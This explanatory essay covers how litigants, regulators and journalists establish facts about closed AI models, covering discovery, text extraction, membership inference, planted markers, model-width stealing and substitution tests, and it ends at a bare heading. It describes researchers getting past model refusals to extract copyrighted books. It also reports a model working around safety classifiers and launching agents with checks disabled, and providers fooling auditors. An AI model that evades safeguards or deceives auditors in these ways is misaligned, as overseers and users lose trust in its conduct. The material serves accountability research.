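# How Outsiders Establish Facts About Closed AI Models in Lawsuits, Investigations and Journalism

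## What is hidden in a closed model, and who needs to know it?

A closed model is an AI model that outsiders can use through a website, an app or a programming interface, but whose developer does not publish the weights or training data. The weights are numbers learned in training. Together with the code that runs the model, they determine how it responds. OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are closed models. Their customers have black-box access, meaning they can only send inputs and read outputs. Normally only the company has white-box access, which also covers the weights and the model's internal activity.

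Many people now have reason to want facts that AI developers don't disclose. Newspapers and authors want to know whether a developer copied their work. State attorneys general ask whether a chatbot endangered children, and whether executives knew. Legislators, journalists and academic researchers ask similar questions, but with different powers and purposes. Anyone with an account can answer some of these questions, but the evidence for others exists only on a company's servers or in its employees' memories. Getting that evidence requires a court, a statute or a source willing to talk.

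### What the developer holds

Closed developers withhold their models' weights, and often basic information such as the models' size and architecture. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, and Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI all scored zero in the category for this basic information.

Training data is nearly as obscure, although the EU's AI Act now requires developers to publish a summary of it. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the amount of text as "more than 10 trillion tokens" (words or pieces of words), the highest range on the form. OpenAI names a single public dataset, the web archive Common Crawl, and none of the private datasets it obtained from third parties. In the field for the most relevant domain names, OpenAI instead lists types of site, such as patent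 repositories and government resources. A publisher could not tell from the seven-page summary whether OpenAI had trained on its archive. In the equivalent form for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) describes its crawlers' reach as "most forms of publicly available online data".

After this first stage, the developer trains the model further to turn it from a text predictor into an assistant. OpenAI says it may train on users' conversations with ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, if their settings allow it. It also says it used text generated by three earlier GPT models and by other models it does not name. It has not released the examples themselves or the rules for scoring the model's answers.

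Each conversation also begins with a system prompt, standing instructions from the developer that can change what the model appears to know. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quoted a passage about export controls and a related suspension from the system prompt of Claude Opus 5. These events happened after the model's training data ends. In the passage, Anthropic instructs the model to confirm what happened and to keep personal opinions out of it. A user who asked about the events would get an accurate answer and could easily mistake it for evidence of what Anthropic had trained the model on.

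A product's behavior also depends on the filters around the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers two products with identical weights, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Fable is for the general public and has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos is for vetted users and relaxes some of those safeguards, so a claim about "the model" can be true of only one of the products. A "helpful-only" version with no safeguards also exists during training. An outsider who tests Fable is testing the weights, system prompt and filters together, and may be unable to tell which produced a refusal.

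Output logs, the stored records of users' prompts and the model's replies, are also hidden. The full set of logs supplies the denominator for any claim about how often something happens. Anthropic reports that its internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or launching helper agents with the checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. An outsider might reproduce one such incident but can't check the percentage without the logs.

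Internal test results are partly public. Developers usually report some tests of a model's capabilities and risks, but *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the paper behind the Stanford scores, identifies sparse descriptions of methods, little outside involvement and poor reproducibility as common weaknesses. Anthropic ran most of the Fable and Mythos tests in-house and published its August 2026 risk report with redactions. Outsiders see the least of the design documents, launch reviews and staff messages that record why a company made its choices. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, observe that such documentation holds insights that are hard to infer from other sources, and that companies therefore guard it.

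The same three authors list seven advantages that a developer has over an opponent. Four are materials of the kind just described: the model, the data, the documentation and the logs. The other three, which people tend to forget, are expertise, computing power and infrastructure. A plaintiff who obtained a complete copy of the weights would still need machines to run them and someone able to interpret the results.

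Public disclosure is not obviously improving. The average score on the Stanford index fell by 17 points in 2025, to 41 out of 100. Some of that fall may be due to the researchers making several indicators harder that year. But the share of companies that agreed to prepare a report for the index also dropped, from 74% to 30%, which harder scoring explains less readily. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) adds that developers increasingly disclose information privately under voluntary commitments and recent laws. Regulators may therefore learn more while the public, including potential plaintiffs, learns nothing new.

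### Five kinds of disputed fact

Disputes about closed models concern five kinds of fact: what the developer trained the model on, how the developer built it, how the model behaves, what the developer knew, and whether a public statement about the model was true. Evidence that settles one of these may be useless for another.

Copyright cases are mostly about training. When The New York Times sued Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023, it did not have the training data, so it prompted the model with parts of its own articles and filed the passages that came back as an exhibit. Training data can be hidden even when a model's weights are public. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors sued Meta, which had published the weights of Llama 2 but withheld the mix of training data, citing competitive reasons.

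The clearest example of hidden facts about how a system is built comes from forensic software. A program called FST estimated the likelihood that a suspect's DNA was in a mixed sample. In 2016 a federal court ordered disclosure of its source code, and an audit then found that the program left out certain weakly informative locations in the genome. Cen and colleagues note that this choice was not apparent from the published method, and that later work showed this omission led to overestimates of the likelihood of guilt. FST was much simpler than a language model, but the same difficulty applies to both, because a description of a method fits many possible programs and the error may be in only one of them.

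Outsiders can investigate a model's behaviour for themselves more often than other facts about it, but the numbers can mislead. Patients' families sued the insurer UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a model used in deciding whether elderly patients should receive care after leaving hospital. Press reports put its error rate at roughly 90%. What this figure shows depends on which decisions it counts. An error rate among denials that patients appealed would differ from one among all denials, and the insurer holds the records of the full set of decisions. A developer may also update or withdraw a model before anyone can examine the version that did the harm.

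A chatbot's replies don't reveal what its company knew. In June 2026, the Florida Attorney General's Office alleged in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* that OpenAI had concealed serious risks of ChatGPT and suppressed internal safety warnings. Thousands of test conversations could show that ChatGPT gave dangerous answers, but only documents or witnesses could show that an employee had warned of this or that a manager had read the warning.

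Finally, outsiders may need to know whether a company's public statements are true. On 14 October 2026, eight more states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), Iowa's attorney general accused the company of calling ChatGPT safe while it coached people towards suicide and gave out dangerous medical advice. OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections". Both are the parties' claims rather than findings. Testing the first requires a definition of "safe", while testing whether protections are "industry-leading" also requires evidence about competitors' products. In a fraud claim, it usually also matters whether the speaker knew the statement was false.

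### How a lawsuit produces evidence

A civil lawsuit in the United States starts with a complaint, in which the plaintiff describes the injury, explains how the defendant caused it and asks the court for a remedy. Florida's complaint against OpenAI is more than 80 pages long. PPC Land (2026) reported that it contains ten counts, names five OpenAI companies and the chief executive, Sam Altman, and seeks up to $10,000 for each violation. Everything in a complaint is an allegation. The defendant can ask the judge to dismiss the case by arguing that the allegations, even if true, would not amount to a legal wrong. A plaintiff whose strongest evidence is inside the company may lose at this stage, before seeing any internal documents.

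If the case survives, the main opportunity is discovery, the stage in which each side can make the other hand over relevant evidence. The National Women's Law Center lists the usual tools: written questions to answer under oath, requests for documents, requests to admit or deny particular facts, and live questioning. Two limits govern all of them in federal court, under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. (State courts, where Florida and the eight other states filed, have their own rules, many of them modelled on the federal ones.)

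One limit is that the evidence must be relevant to a claim or defence in the case, and a party can resist disclosure by arguing that it is not. In *Mehrara v. Canada*, a visa applicant wanted to know how a software tool had shaped an immigration officer's refusal. The court regarded the tool as organising information rather than making decisions, so it treated the officer's working notes as irrelevant, and the applicant did not get them.

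Proportionality is the other limit: the burden of producing evidence must be reasonable given its value to the case. The text of Rule 26, in the University of Iowa's *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*, directs the court to consider

- the importance of the issues at stake,
- the amount of money in dispute,
- each side's access to the information,
- each side's resources,
- how much the evidence would help to resolve the issues, and
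- whether the burden or expense outweighs the likely benefit.

A developer will emphasize the last of these factors, and an outsider the third, since by definition only the developer has access. How judges weigh the factors varies a good deal from case to case. Trade secrecy does not automatically defeat a request, because the court can issue a protective order limiting who may see the evidence and what they may do with it.

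A deposition is the live questioning of a witness under oath before trial, with a word-for-word transcript. By default, each side may take ten depositions, each limited to one day of seven hours. A party can also depose the company itself. The company must then choose people to speak for it, and they must testify to what is "known or reasonably available to the organization", so they cannot avoid a question just by saying they don't personally know the answer.

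A subpoena is a legally binding demand for documents or testimony, and it can reach people and companies outside the lawsuit. This matters when the defendant is an employer or a hospital that bought its AI system from another company. Outsiders get more protection than the parties do. *Rule 45. Subpoena* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois) requires a judge to cancel or narrow a demand that imposes an undue burden. A judge may also cancel or narrow one that would expose a trade secret, unless the party asking shows a substantial need that it cannot otherwise meet without undue hardship. A person who ignores a valid subpoena without adequate excuse may be held in contempt of court.

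Most of this happens well before any trial, and many cases never reach one. The parties may settle, or a judge may decide the case on the undisputed evidence, which is called summary judgment. At trial, the judge decides which evidence the jury may hear, including any expert's tests of a model. The plaintiff must then prove the case by a "preponderance of the evidence", which U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases* explains as more likely than not. Some civil matters require the stricter "clear and convincing evidence", as LawShelf notes. Under the ordinary standard, the plaintiff loses if the evidence is evenly balanced, so missing evidence tends to help the developer.

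### Investigations by officials and the press

A regulator can often demand evidence before it has sued anyone. Agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission issue subpoenas under their own statutes, and courts enforce them if the recipient refuses. An agency can open an investigation without proof that anyone broke the law, but it needs proof when it seeks a penalty or an order. In a civil case, the standard is then usually "more likely than not". State attorneys general can investigate as well as sue, and some can prosecute. Before filing its civil suit, Florida opened a separate criminal investigation into ChatGPT's possible part in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University (ConsumerAffairs, 2026). To convict anyone, prosecutors would have to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

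Congressional committees can also subpoena documents and witnesses. They do not decide liability, so no standard of proof applies, and a committee's report may rest on whatever evidence persuades a majority of its members. Its findings can still be useful to others because a hearing puts company officials on the record, often under oath.

Journalists cannot compel anyone to disclose information. They work from interviews, leaks, public records and their own tests of the product. Their editors decide how much proof a story needs, with the risk of a defamation suit in mind. But journalists don't need a judge's permission to pursue a question, and they can publish what they find, whereas a court may order a litigant with better documents to keep them confidential.

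All of this describes the United States, where most of the leading developers are based and discovery is unusually broad. In much of continental Europe, a litigant has no general right to search the other side's files and must normally identify a particular document and persuade the judge to order its production. An American litigant seeking evidence abroad can use a treaty, the Hague Evidence Convention, but the US Supreme Court held in *Aérospatiale* (1987) that a court may instead apply American rules directly to a foreign company that is a party to the suit. A claimant in Germany or France can ask a US federal court to order a person or company in its district to provide evidence for the foreign case, though the judge may refuse.

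## Can questioning a model show what it was trained on?

A copyright owner with an ordinary user account can start collecting evidence before filing a lawsuit. The main technique is extraction, getting a model to reproduce text from its training data closely enough to show copying. Extraction works on passages the model has memorized. A model's weights don't store the training data as files, but training can encode a passage in them so firmly that the model can generate it almost word for word. Researchers suspect this happens mostly to texts that appear many times in the training data, such as famous novels, widely copied news stories and song lyrics.

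### Extraction step by step

A tester gives the model the opening of a text, asks it to continue, and compares the continuation with the original. A match is evidence that the model was trained on the text only if the tester can rule out other explanations.

Chance is the easiest explanation to rule out, provided the match is long. Suppose a model never trained on a certain novel could still predict each next word correctly half the time, which is a generous assumption. It would get ten words in a row right about once in a thousand tries. For 100 words in a row, the odds fall to about one in a million trillion trillion, so a match would be very unlikely even in ten thousand attempts.

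Proverbs, legal boilerplate and famous quotations appear in many places, so a model that reproduces them may not have learned them from the plaintiff's work. The tester therefore needs long passages that are distinctive to that work, and should count only words that were not already in the prompt. The tester also has to switch off live web search, because a chatbot that can search may fetch an article and quote from it. That may be copying too, but it isn't evidence that the model was trained on the article.

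Two controls help to check the procedure. The tester can try it on a text that first appeared after the model's training ended. If the model reproduces passages from it, a search tool, a leak or a loose matching rule is producing the matches. The tester can also give the same prompts to an older model whose training ended before the disputed text existed. Its replies show how much of the text is predictable from the opening and the subject alone. Older models often predict text less well, so it is best to use one close to the tested model in age and ability. Both controls rely on the developer's statement of when training ended.

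In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) applied the technique to four commercial models in August and September 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. They tested thirteen books. An earlier study had found that an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, had heavily memorized most of them, so the selection favored successful extraction.

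The researchers split the first sentence or two of each book into two parts, gave the model the first part and told it to continue the text verbatim. They went on only if a single unbroken run of matching words covered at least 60% of the withheld part. They then supplied no more of the book and kept asking the model to continue until it refused, signaled the end of the story or reached the request limit. Gemini and Grok complied with the opening request. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers had to get around their safeguards. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, this took 258 attempts with Claude and 5,179 with GPT-4.1.

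The scoring counted only long, nearly verbatim passages. A program found every run of words that the output shared with the book, joined runs separated by no more than two words, and discarded anything shorter than 20 words. It then joined the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words and kept only passages with at least 100 matching words. The score was the number of matching words in those passages divided by the number of words in the book. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were as follows.

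| Model | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of continuing the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

These figures can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers tuned the settings separately for each one. This book is also not typical, since most runs on books still in copyright recovered 10% or less. But Claude also produced nearly all of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, and even the 4% from GPT-4.1 comes to about 3,200 words. As a control, the researchers tried *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published on 31 July 2025, at least six months after every model's stated training cutoff. All four models failed at the opening stage.

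Such long matches would be hard to explain unless the model had been trained on the text. But they don't show how much of the work the developer used. For all but the four books that Claude reproduced almost whole, Ahmed and colleagues therefore claim only that the reproduced passages were in the training data. The matches also don't show where the developer got the text. A bought copy, a pirated copy and a fan's upload would all lead to the same output, and telling them apart usually requires searching the training data.

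### The objection that the prompts were contrived

An exhibit in The New York Times's suit against Microsoft and OpenAI has 100 examples in which GPT-4, given the start of an article, produced long passages of the rest. Other examples in the complaint came from products that search the web, so they are not evidence about training.

OpenAI replied in a blog post in January 2024 that the Times had manipulated its prompts, often by including long excerpts from the articles. It added that the articles were years old and had spread to many other websites. In a court filing the following month, it said that the Times had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get these results and had violated OpenAI's terms of use in the process.

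As an answer to the charge that OpenAI trained on the articles, most of this is weak. A prompt containing an article's opening paragraphs does not contain the later ones, and tens of thousands of attempts are far too few to produce long passages by accident. The point about other websites is better, since the model could have learned an article from somebody else's copy. The objection has most force against a different charge, that ChatGPT gives readers a free substitute for the newspaper. That depends on what ordinary users ask and receive, which only their conversations can show. (Whether lawyers must disclose the prompts that failed is a dispute of its own.)

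The Munich Regional Court (LG München I) considered a similar objection in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), its judgment of 11 November 2025 in *GEMA v. OpenAI*. GEMA, which licenses music on behalf of songwriters and publishers, had sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine German songs. Its lawyers put plain questions to GPT-4 and to custom chatbots built on GPT-4o, asking for a song's text, its writer, its chorus, and its first and second verses. They switched off web search in the custom chatbots and added an instruction describing the chatbot as an expert who knew all song lyrics. The replies contained altered but clearly recognizable versions of the lyrics.

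OpenAI argued that a user can provoke a chatbot into producing almost anything. To show this, it wrote a riddle with thirteen small tasks, such as giving another word for "without breath", multiplying six by six and naming the goalkeeper in Germany's 2014 World Cup team. Put together, the answers formed lines from two of the disputed songs. The judges accepted that provocation is possible but thought the riddle helped GEMA's case, because steering a chatbot so elaborately is nothing like asking it for a song's lyrics. They also ruled out that the chatbot had reproduced the lyrics by chance, given the length and complexity of the texts.

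The ruling is of limited use as a precedent for proving what a model was trained on, because OpenAI did not dispute that the lyrics were in its training data. GEMA needed the outputs to prove that the models had retained the lyrics, which LG München I treated as a reproduction in its own right under copyright law. For cases where the training data is unknown, the court pointed to research that measures how confidently a model generates a text, but it did not have to apply that research. The judgment is also not final, because OpenAI appealed to the Higher Regional Court in Munich. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) described the case as still under appeal on 19 August 2026. That article covers GEMA's second victory in the same court, against the AI music generator Suno on 31 July 2026. Suno did not dispute its training data either, according to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional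 Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*.

American plaintiffs have used extraction less so far. Ahmed and colleagues note that the judges in *Kadrey v. Meta* and *Bartz v. Anthropic*, both brought by authors, remarked on the lack of compelling evidence that the models could output copies of the plaintiffs' books. Neither case depended on whether the company had used the books, since there was other evidence that it had.

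### When the text does not come back

A failed extraction shows very little about whether a model was trained on a book. Extraction failed at the opening stage on all four models for *The Duchess War*, one of the thirteen books, as it did for the novel that none of the developers could have used. Yet *The Duchess War* is in Books3, a collection of books that had circulated online since 2020. It may have been in the training data of all four models or of none, and the test can't show which.

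A developer that points to a plaintiff's failed prompts has not shown that the work was absent from the training data. Models memorize only part of that data, and a developer can train a model to refuse requests for copyrighted text or filter the text out of its replies. The tester may also have started in the wrong place. In the main experiments by Ahmed and colleagues, GPT-4.1 always refused to continue after a book's first chapter, but they recovered more when they started again from the first sentence of each chapter and retried after refusals. They describe their results as a loose lower bound on what the models had memorized.

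Testing a model also becomes harder over time. The researchers notified the developers on 9 September 2025, and by 29 November Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat interface.

People can also easily mistake a resemblance for extraction. When GPT-4.1 was asked to continue *A Game of Thrones*, it produced pages with the right characters and much of the right plot, but it scored zero because no passage met the 100-word rule. It could have learned the characters and plot from the novel, or from summaries and fan sites.

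### Membership inference

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given text was in a model's training data, and it does not require the model to reproduce anything. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each token). It tends to assign higher probabilities to the words of a text from its training data than to those of a similar text from elsewhere. In the simplest version, the tester runs the text through the model and calculates the average surprise,

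L = −(1/n) × [log p(w₁) + log p(w₂) + … + log p(wₙ)],

where p(wᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the i-th word after reading the ones before it. If L is below a chosen threshold, the tester classes the text as a member of the training data. Some texts are easy for any model to predict, so better tests compare the score with that of a second model.

This is much weaker evidence than a long extracted passage, and it is harder to obtain. Many closed services do not reveal the probabilities, and Ahmed and colleagues had to work without them. The signal is also faint, because a developer typically uses each document only once in the main stage of training. Some of the best published results were misleading because the member texts were older than the non-members or differed from them in some other way, so the tests may have been detecting date or style rather than membership.

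Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, asked whether a membership inference test could serve as evidence against a developer who wanted to defeat it. They framed this as a dispute between a prosecutor, an accused developer and a judge. The prosecutor has a text, can query the model, and claims that the developer trained on that text. The developer may have paraphrased the text before using it. The judge cannot see the training data and has to decide by applying a fixed threshold to the test score. The test counts as robust only if a paraphrase that preserves the text's meaning does not change the decision.

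The researchers then trained a small open model, Llama 3.2 3B, on scientific preprints, biomedical papers, Wikipedia, the forum Hacker News and general web pages. They trained other copies of the model on paraphrases of the same texts. An AI model paraphrased each prose section three times, and a program picked the version that best kept the meaning while changing the wording. A harsher treatment also removed layout, names, numbers and dates.

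The researchers ran nine tests. One was a control that used only the words in a text, not the model. It did little better than chance, which suggests that the members and non-members were not obviously different kinds of text. The other eight worked moderately well on the original texts. They were scored by the probability that a random member looks more like a member than a random non-member does, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their average score was between 0.66 and 0.69 across the five sources. Paraphrasing the texts reduced it to between 0.56 and 0.60, and the harsher treatment reduced it to between 0.52 and 0.55.

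The best test, which used a second model for comparison, scored 0.84 to 0.92 before paraphrasing and 0.67 to 0.75 afterwards. At a threshold that wrongly flagged only 1% of non-members, it caught 12% to 20% of members before paraphrasing and 3% to 8% afterwards. These figures come from training that adjusted only a small number of added weights. When the researchers adjusted all the weights, the tests still scored 0.7 to 0.8 after paraphrasing.

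The tests may work less well in a real case than in these experiments, where the model went through the texts three times and the testers had its probabilities and a well-matched set of non-members. An outsider can't count on any of these with a closed model. On the other hand, the developer who paraphrases the texts is hypothetical. Ertan and colleagues argue that the models trained on paraphrases still learned the content, since they scored 52.8 on average when AI judges graded their answers to questions, against 49.5 for models trained on the originals. But the model had scored 47.8 before any of this training, so the measure was not very sensitive to what it learned. Paraphrasing makes the test miss texts that the developer did use, but it gives no reason to distrust a positive result. The danger with a positive result is that a threshold that suits one kind of writing may flag too many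 texts of another kind that the developer did not use.

Even with a well-set threshold, most of the texts a test flags may not have been in the training data. Suppose a test flags 20% of the texts that were in the training data and 1% of those that were not. A text from the training data is then 20 times as likely to be flagged as one from outside it, a figure known as the likelihood ratio. Suppose also that 1% of 100,000 candidate texts were in the training data. The test flags 200 of the 1,000 texts that were in the data and 990 of the 99,000 that were not, so only about 17% of the 1,190 flagged texts were in the training data.

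The same calculation is shorter in odds: 1 to 99 before the test, multiplied by 20, gives 20 to 99. The flag alone would not meet the civil standard of "more likely than not". If half the candidate texts had been in the training data, the same flag would mean a 95% chance, so a plaintiff needs other evidence to raise the starting odds, such as server records of the developer's crawler visiting the site. A negative result barely changes the estimate, lowering the chance that the text was in the training data from 1% to about 0.8%.

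Testing a whole collection is more promising. At the assumed 1% false-alarm rate, a publisher that ran the same test on 1,000 of its articles should expect about ten flags if the developer had used none of them. Two hundred flags would be strong evidence that the developer had used many of the articles, though nobody could be sure about any particular one. Researchers call this dataset inference. It depends on the 1% rate being accurate for that publisher's style and subjects. To check the rate, the publisher needs comparable texts that the developer cannot have had, such as unpublished drafts.

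### Texts planted as markers

A publisher can test whether a model was trained on its web pages by planting a marker in them beforehand, a made-up text that exists nowhere else. Suppose the publisher generates 1,000 random sentences by the same method, picks one at random to hide in its pages, and keeps the other 999 secret. Later it measures how strongly the model predicts each sentence. If the developer never trained on those pages, the hidden sentence has only a one in 1,000 chance of being the most strongly predicted. The random choice guarantees that figure, so there is no need to argue about whether the comparison texts are really comparable.

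Getting the model to memorize the marker is difficult. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), Meeus and colleagues inserted invented sentences into books and trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on those books. They could not detect medium-length sentences even after 100 repetitions. Longer sentences, repeated about 1,000 times, scored 0.75 on the scale described above. A developer who removes duplicate text before training would probably remove most of those repetitions, and Ertan and colleagues note that repeated paraphrasing can also defeat markers.

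A marker also cannot show who did the copying. The lyrics website Genius alternated straight and curly apostrophes in its texts to spell "red handed" in Morse code, and in 2019 it said it had found the pattern in lyrics displayed by Google. Google answered that it had licensed the lyrics from other companies. An AI developer could likewise say that someone else copied the text and that it only bought the dataset or found the copy on another site. Markers cannot help trace text that a developer collected before the publisher added them, which for most newspapers and authors means nearly everything they have written.

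## Can outputs reveal a model's size, identity or origin?

A model's outputs depend on its design as well as its training data. In 2024, researchers used outputs to measure one dimension of several closed models exactly. Outsiders have had much less success proving that one company trained its model on another's.

### Measuring a model's width

Before producing each word, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, the internal vector. It multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix, part of its weights, to get a score for every word in its vocabulary. Words with higher scores are more likely to come next. The vocabulary is much longer than the vector. Meta's first Llama models, for example, had vocabularies of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and vectors of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers. Because so many scores are computed from so few numbers, they can't all vary independently.

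A toy model has a vocabulary of five words and an internal vector of two numbers. The matrix also holds two numbers for each word. To score a word, the model multiplies the word's first number by the vector's first number and the word's second number by the vector's second, then adds the results. In this example, three prompts produce the vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 0).

| Word | Numbers in the matrix | Score, prompt A | Score, prompt B | Score, prompt C |
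|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| dog | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| sat | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| ran | 2, 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| the | 1, −1 | −1 | 2 | 5 |

An outsider sees only the scores. In every row, the score for prompt C is twice the score for B minus the score for A. For "ran", that is 2 × 7 − 4 = 10. With a two-number vector, the list for every further prompt must also be a mixture of the lists for A and B, as long as those two are not multiples of each other. With a three-number vector, the list for C would usually not be a mixture of the first two, but a fourth list would then be a mixture of the first three. The tester therefore collects lists until new ones are mixtures of the old ones. The number of independent lists is the length of the vector, which researchers call the model's width.

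Real scores contain rounding errors, so the lists never fit perfectly, and the tester has to look for a sharp drop in how much each further list adds. A bigger obstacle is that commercial services don't report scores for the whole vocabulary. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, got around this with logit bias, a setting that let customers raise the scores of chosen words. OpenAI's service reported probabilities for the five most likely words, so the researchers pushed four words at a time into the top five alongside a reference word, calculated each word's score relative to the reference word's, and repeated this through the vocabulary.

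With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tried the method on five of its models. They found widths of 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, for one or two dollars each. Measuring two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed all five results but asked the researchers not to publish the GPT-3.5 Turbo widths. They also recovered the whole final matrix of ada for $4 and of babbage for $12, apart from a mathematical transformation that the method cannot determine. They saw no obvious way to reach any deeper layer.

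The method is now mostly of historical interest because OpenAI and Google changed their services to block it or make it more expensive. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) listed Anthropic's service as returning no word probabilities in March 2025. A developer can also fake the result. Carlini and colleagues added small random components to GPT-2 Small, which made its width appear to be 1,024 instead of 768.

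### Estimates and leaks of parameter counts

A model's size usually means its parameter count, the total number of weights. Width alone doesn't determine this count. In a standard design, it is roughly 12 × the number of layers × the width squared, excluding the vocabulary matrices. A model with a width of 2,048 could have 24 layers and 1.2 billion weights, or 48 layers and 2.4 billion. The formula fails for models that divide their layers into "experts" and use only a few of them for each word.

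In 2021 Leo Gao, of the research group EleutherAI, estimated the sizes of OpenAI's commercial models by comparing their benchmark scores with those OpenAI's GPT-3 paper reported for models of several sizes. Gao concluded that ada had about 350 million weights and babbage about 1.3 billion. Carlini and colleagues later recovered the widths of both models, which match those in the GPT-3 paper for models of those sizes. This supports Gao's estimates. But Gao relied on OpenAI's published figures, and OpenAI withheld such details for GPT-4.

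Apparent leaks have a worse record. In October 2023, a paper by Microsoft researchers gave the size of GPT-3.5 Turbo as 20 billion parameters, and many readers took this for inside knowledge. The researchers then withdrew the paper, explaining that the number came from a press article and that they could not verify it. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues, who had independently discovered the same weakness as Carlini's team, estimated the model's width at about 4,096. That is typical of models with about 7 billion parameters, though a mixture-of-experts model could have many more. A figure of about 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4, attributed to unnamed sources, spread in 2023, and OpenAI did not confirm it. It may be right, but articles repeating it are not additional evidence.

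### Is the service running the model it advertises?

Companies that sell access to models hosted on their own machines can save money by secretly answering some requests with a cheaper model. Asking the model what it is doesn't reliably reveal the switch. In tests by Cai and colleagues, open models could usually name their family and developer, but fewer than 5% of their answers about technical details such as size were right. A system prompt telling a model that it was Meta's LLaMA often made it give the wrong name.

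A better method is to send the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then compare the two sets of replies. Models choose words partly at random, so the tester has to compare frequencies. Suppose the trusted copy answers a question with "blue" 80% of the time and "red" 20%, while the service gives each answer half the time. Two replies from the trusted copy agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), two from the service agree 50% of the time, and so do one from each. The difference between the sets is

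0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18.

The squared maximum mean discrepancy measures the difference between two sets of replies, and would be zero if the frequencies of the replies were the same in both. For longer replies, the calculation uses the number of positions at which two replies have the same token. To find out whether chance could explain the difference, the tester repeatedly shuffles the replies between the two sets and recalculates it. If 3% of the shuffles give a difference at least as large as the original, the p-value is 0.03.

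The test works poorly when the substitute is a compressed copy of the same model, with its weights rounded to save memory. For smaller models, Cai and colleagues found that it detected such copies less than 20% of the time, and often only about 5% of the time, which was also its false-alarm rate. Earlier researchers had trained classifiers to recognize models by their writing style. These could tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger from smaller models in the same series with about 80%. When Cai and colleagues tried this approach on compressed copies, accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing. Such a classifier also attributes every text to one of the models it was trained to recognize, even if the text came from another model.

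Testers can also wrongly accuse honest hosts, who run the same model with different settings and hidden instructions that change the frequencies too. The company TokenRhythm Technologies designed the test in *API-TAIL* (2026) to allow for this. The tester runs a copy of the advertised model and calculates how improbable each reply is under that copy. Differences in settings tend to shift the probabilities of all the replies together, so the tester first corrects for any shared shift. The tester then counts the replies that are still extremely improbable and compares the count with a threshold from honest configurations.

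The researchers tried this on 26 services hosting two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. They had classed the services as honest based on documentation and a short probe. Each test used 200 requests and cost less than 16 cents in fees. No service had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. The following table gives the detection rates when another model wrote 10% of the replies that should have come from Qwen3.8-27B.

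| Substitute | Replies of up to 30 tokens | Replies of up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, hosted by another company | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, hosted by its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |

The method easily detects a substitute from another company, but it can completely miss the previous version of the same model. Doubling the number of requests to 400 still gave a detection rate of zero for the previous version. Two older methods, one of them a version of the comparison described above, did worse. With thresholds set to tolerate the same range of honest settings, both missed every 10% substitution in the main tests with short replies.

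These results are for open models, because the tester needs the advertised model's weights. Someone who buys Claude through a reseller could compare the replies with those from Anthropic's own service. If the suspect is Anthropic itself, outsiders have no independent copy to compare with. They could show that the replies have changed since an earlier date, but not which model produced them. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes using the reasoning summaries that hosted services show their users, which requires no privileged access.

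A provider can also cheat by recognizing likely test prompts and sending only those to the genuine model. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated a related trick, in which the developer answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Access to the model's internal activity was decisive for catching it, though the experiment used 1,500 small classifiers, not language models. Cai and colleagues suggest secure hardware that certifies which model produced a reply, but the provider would have to agree to install it.

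### Did one company train on another's model?

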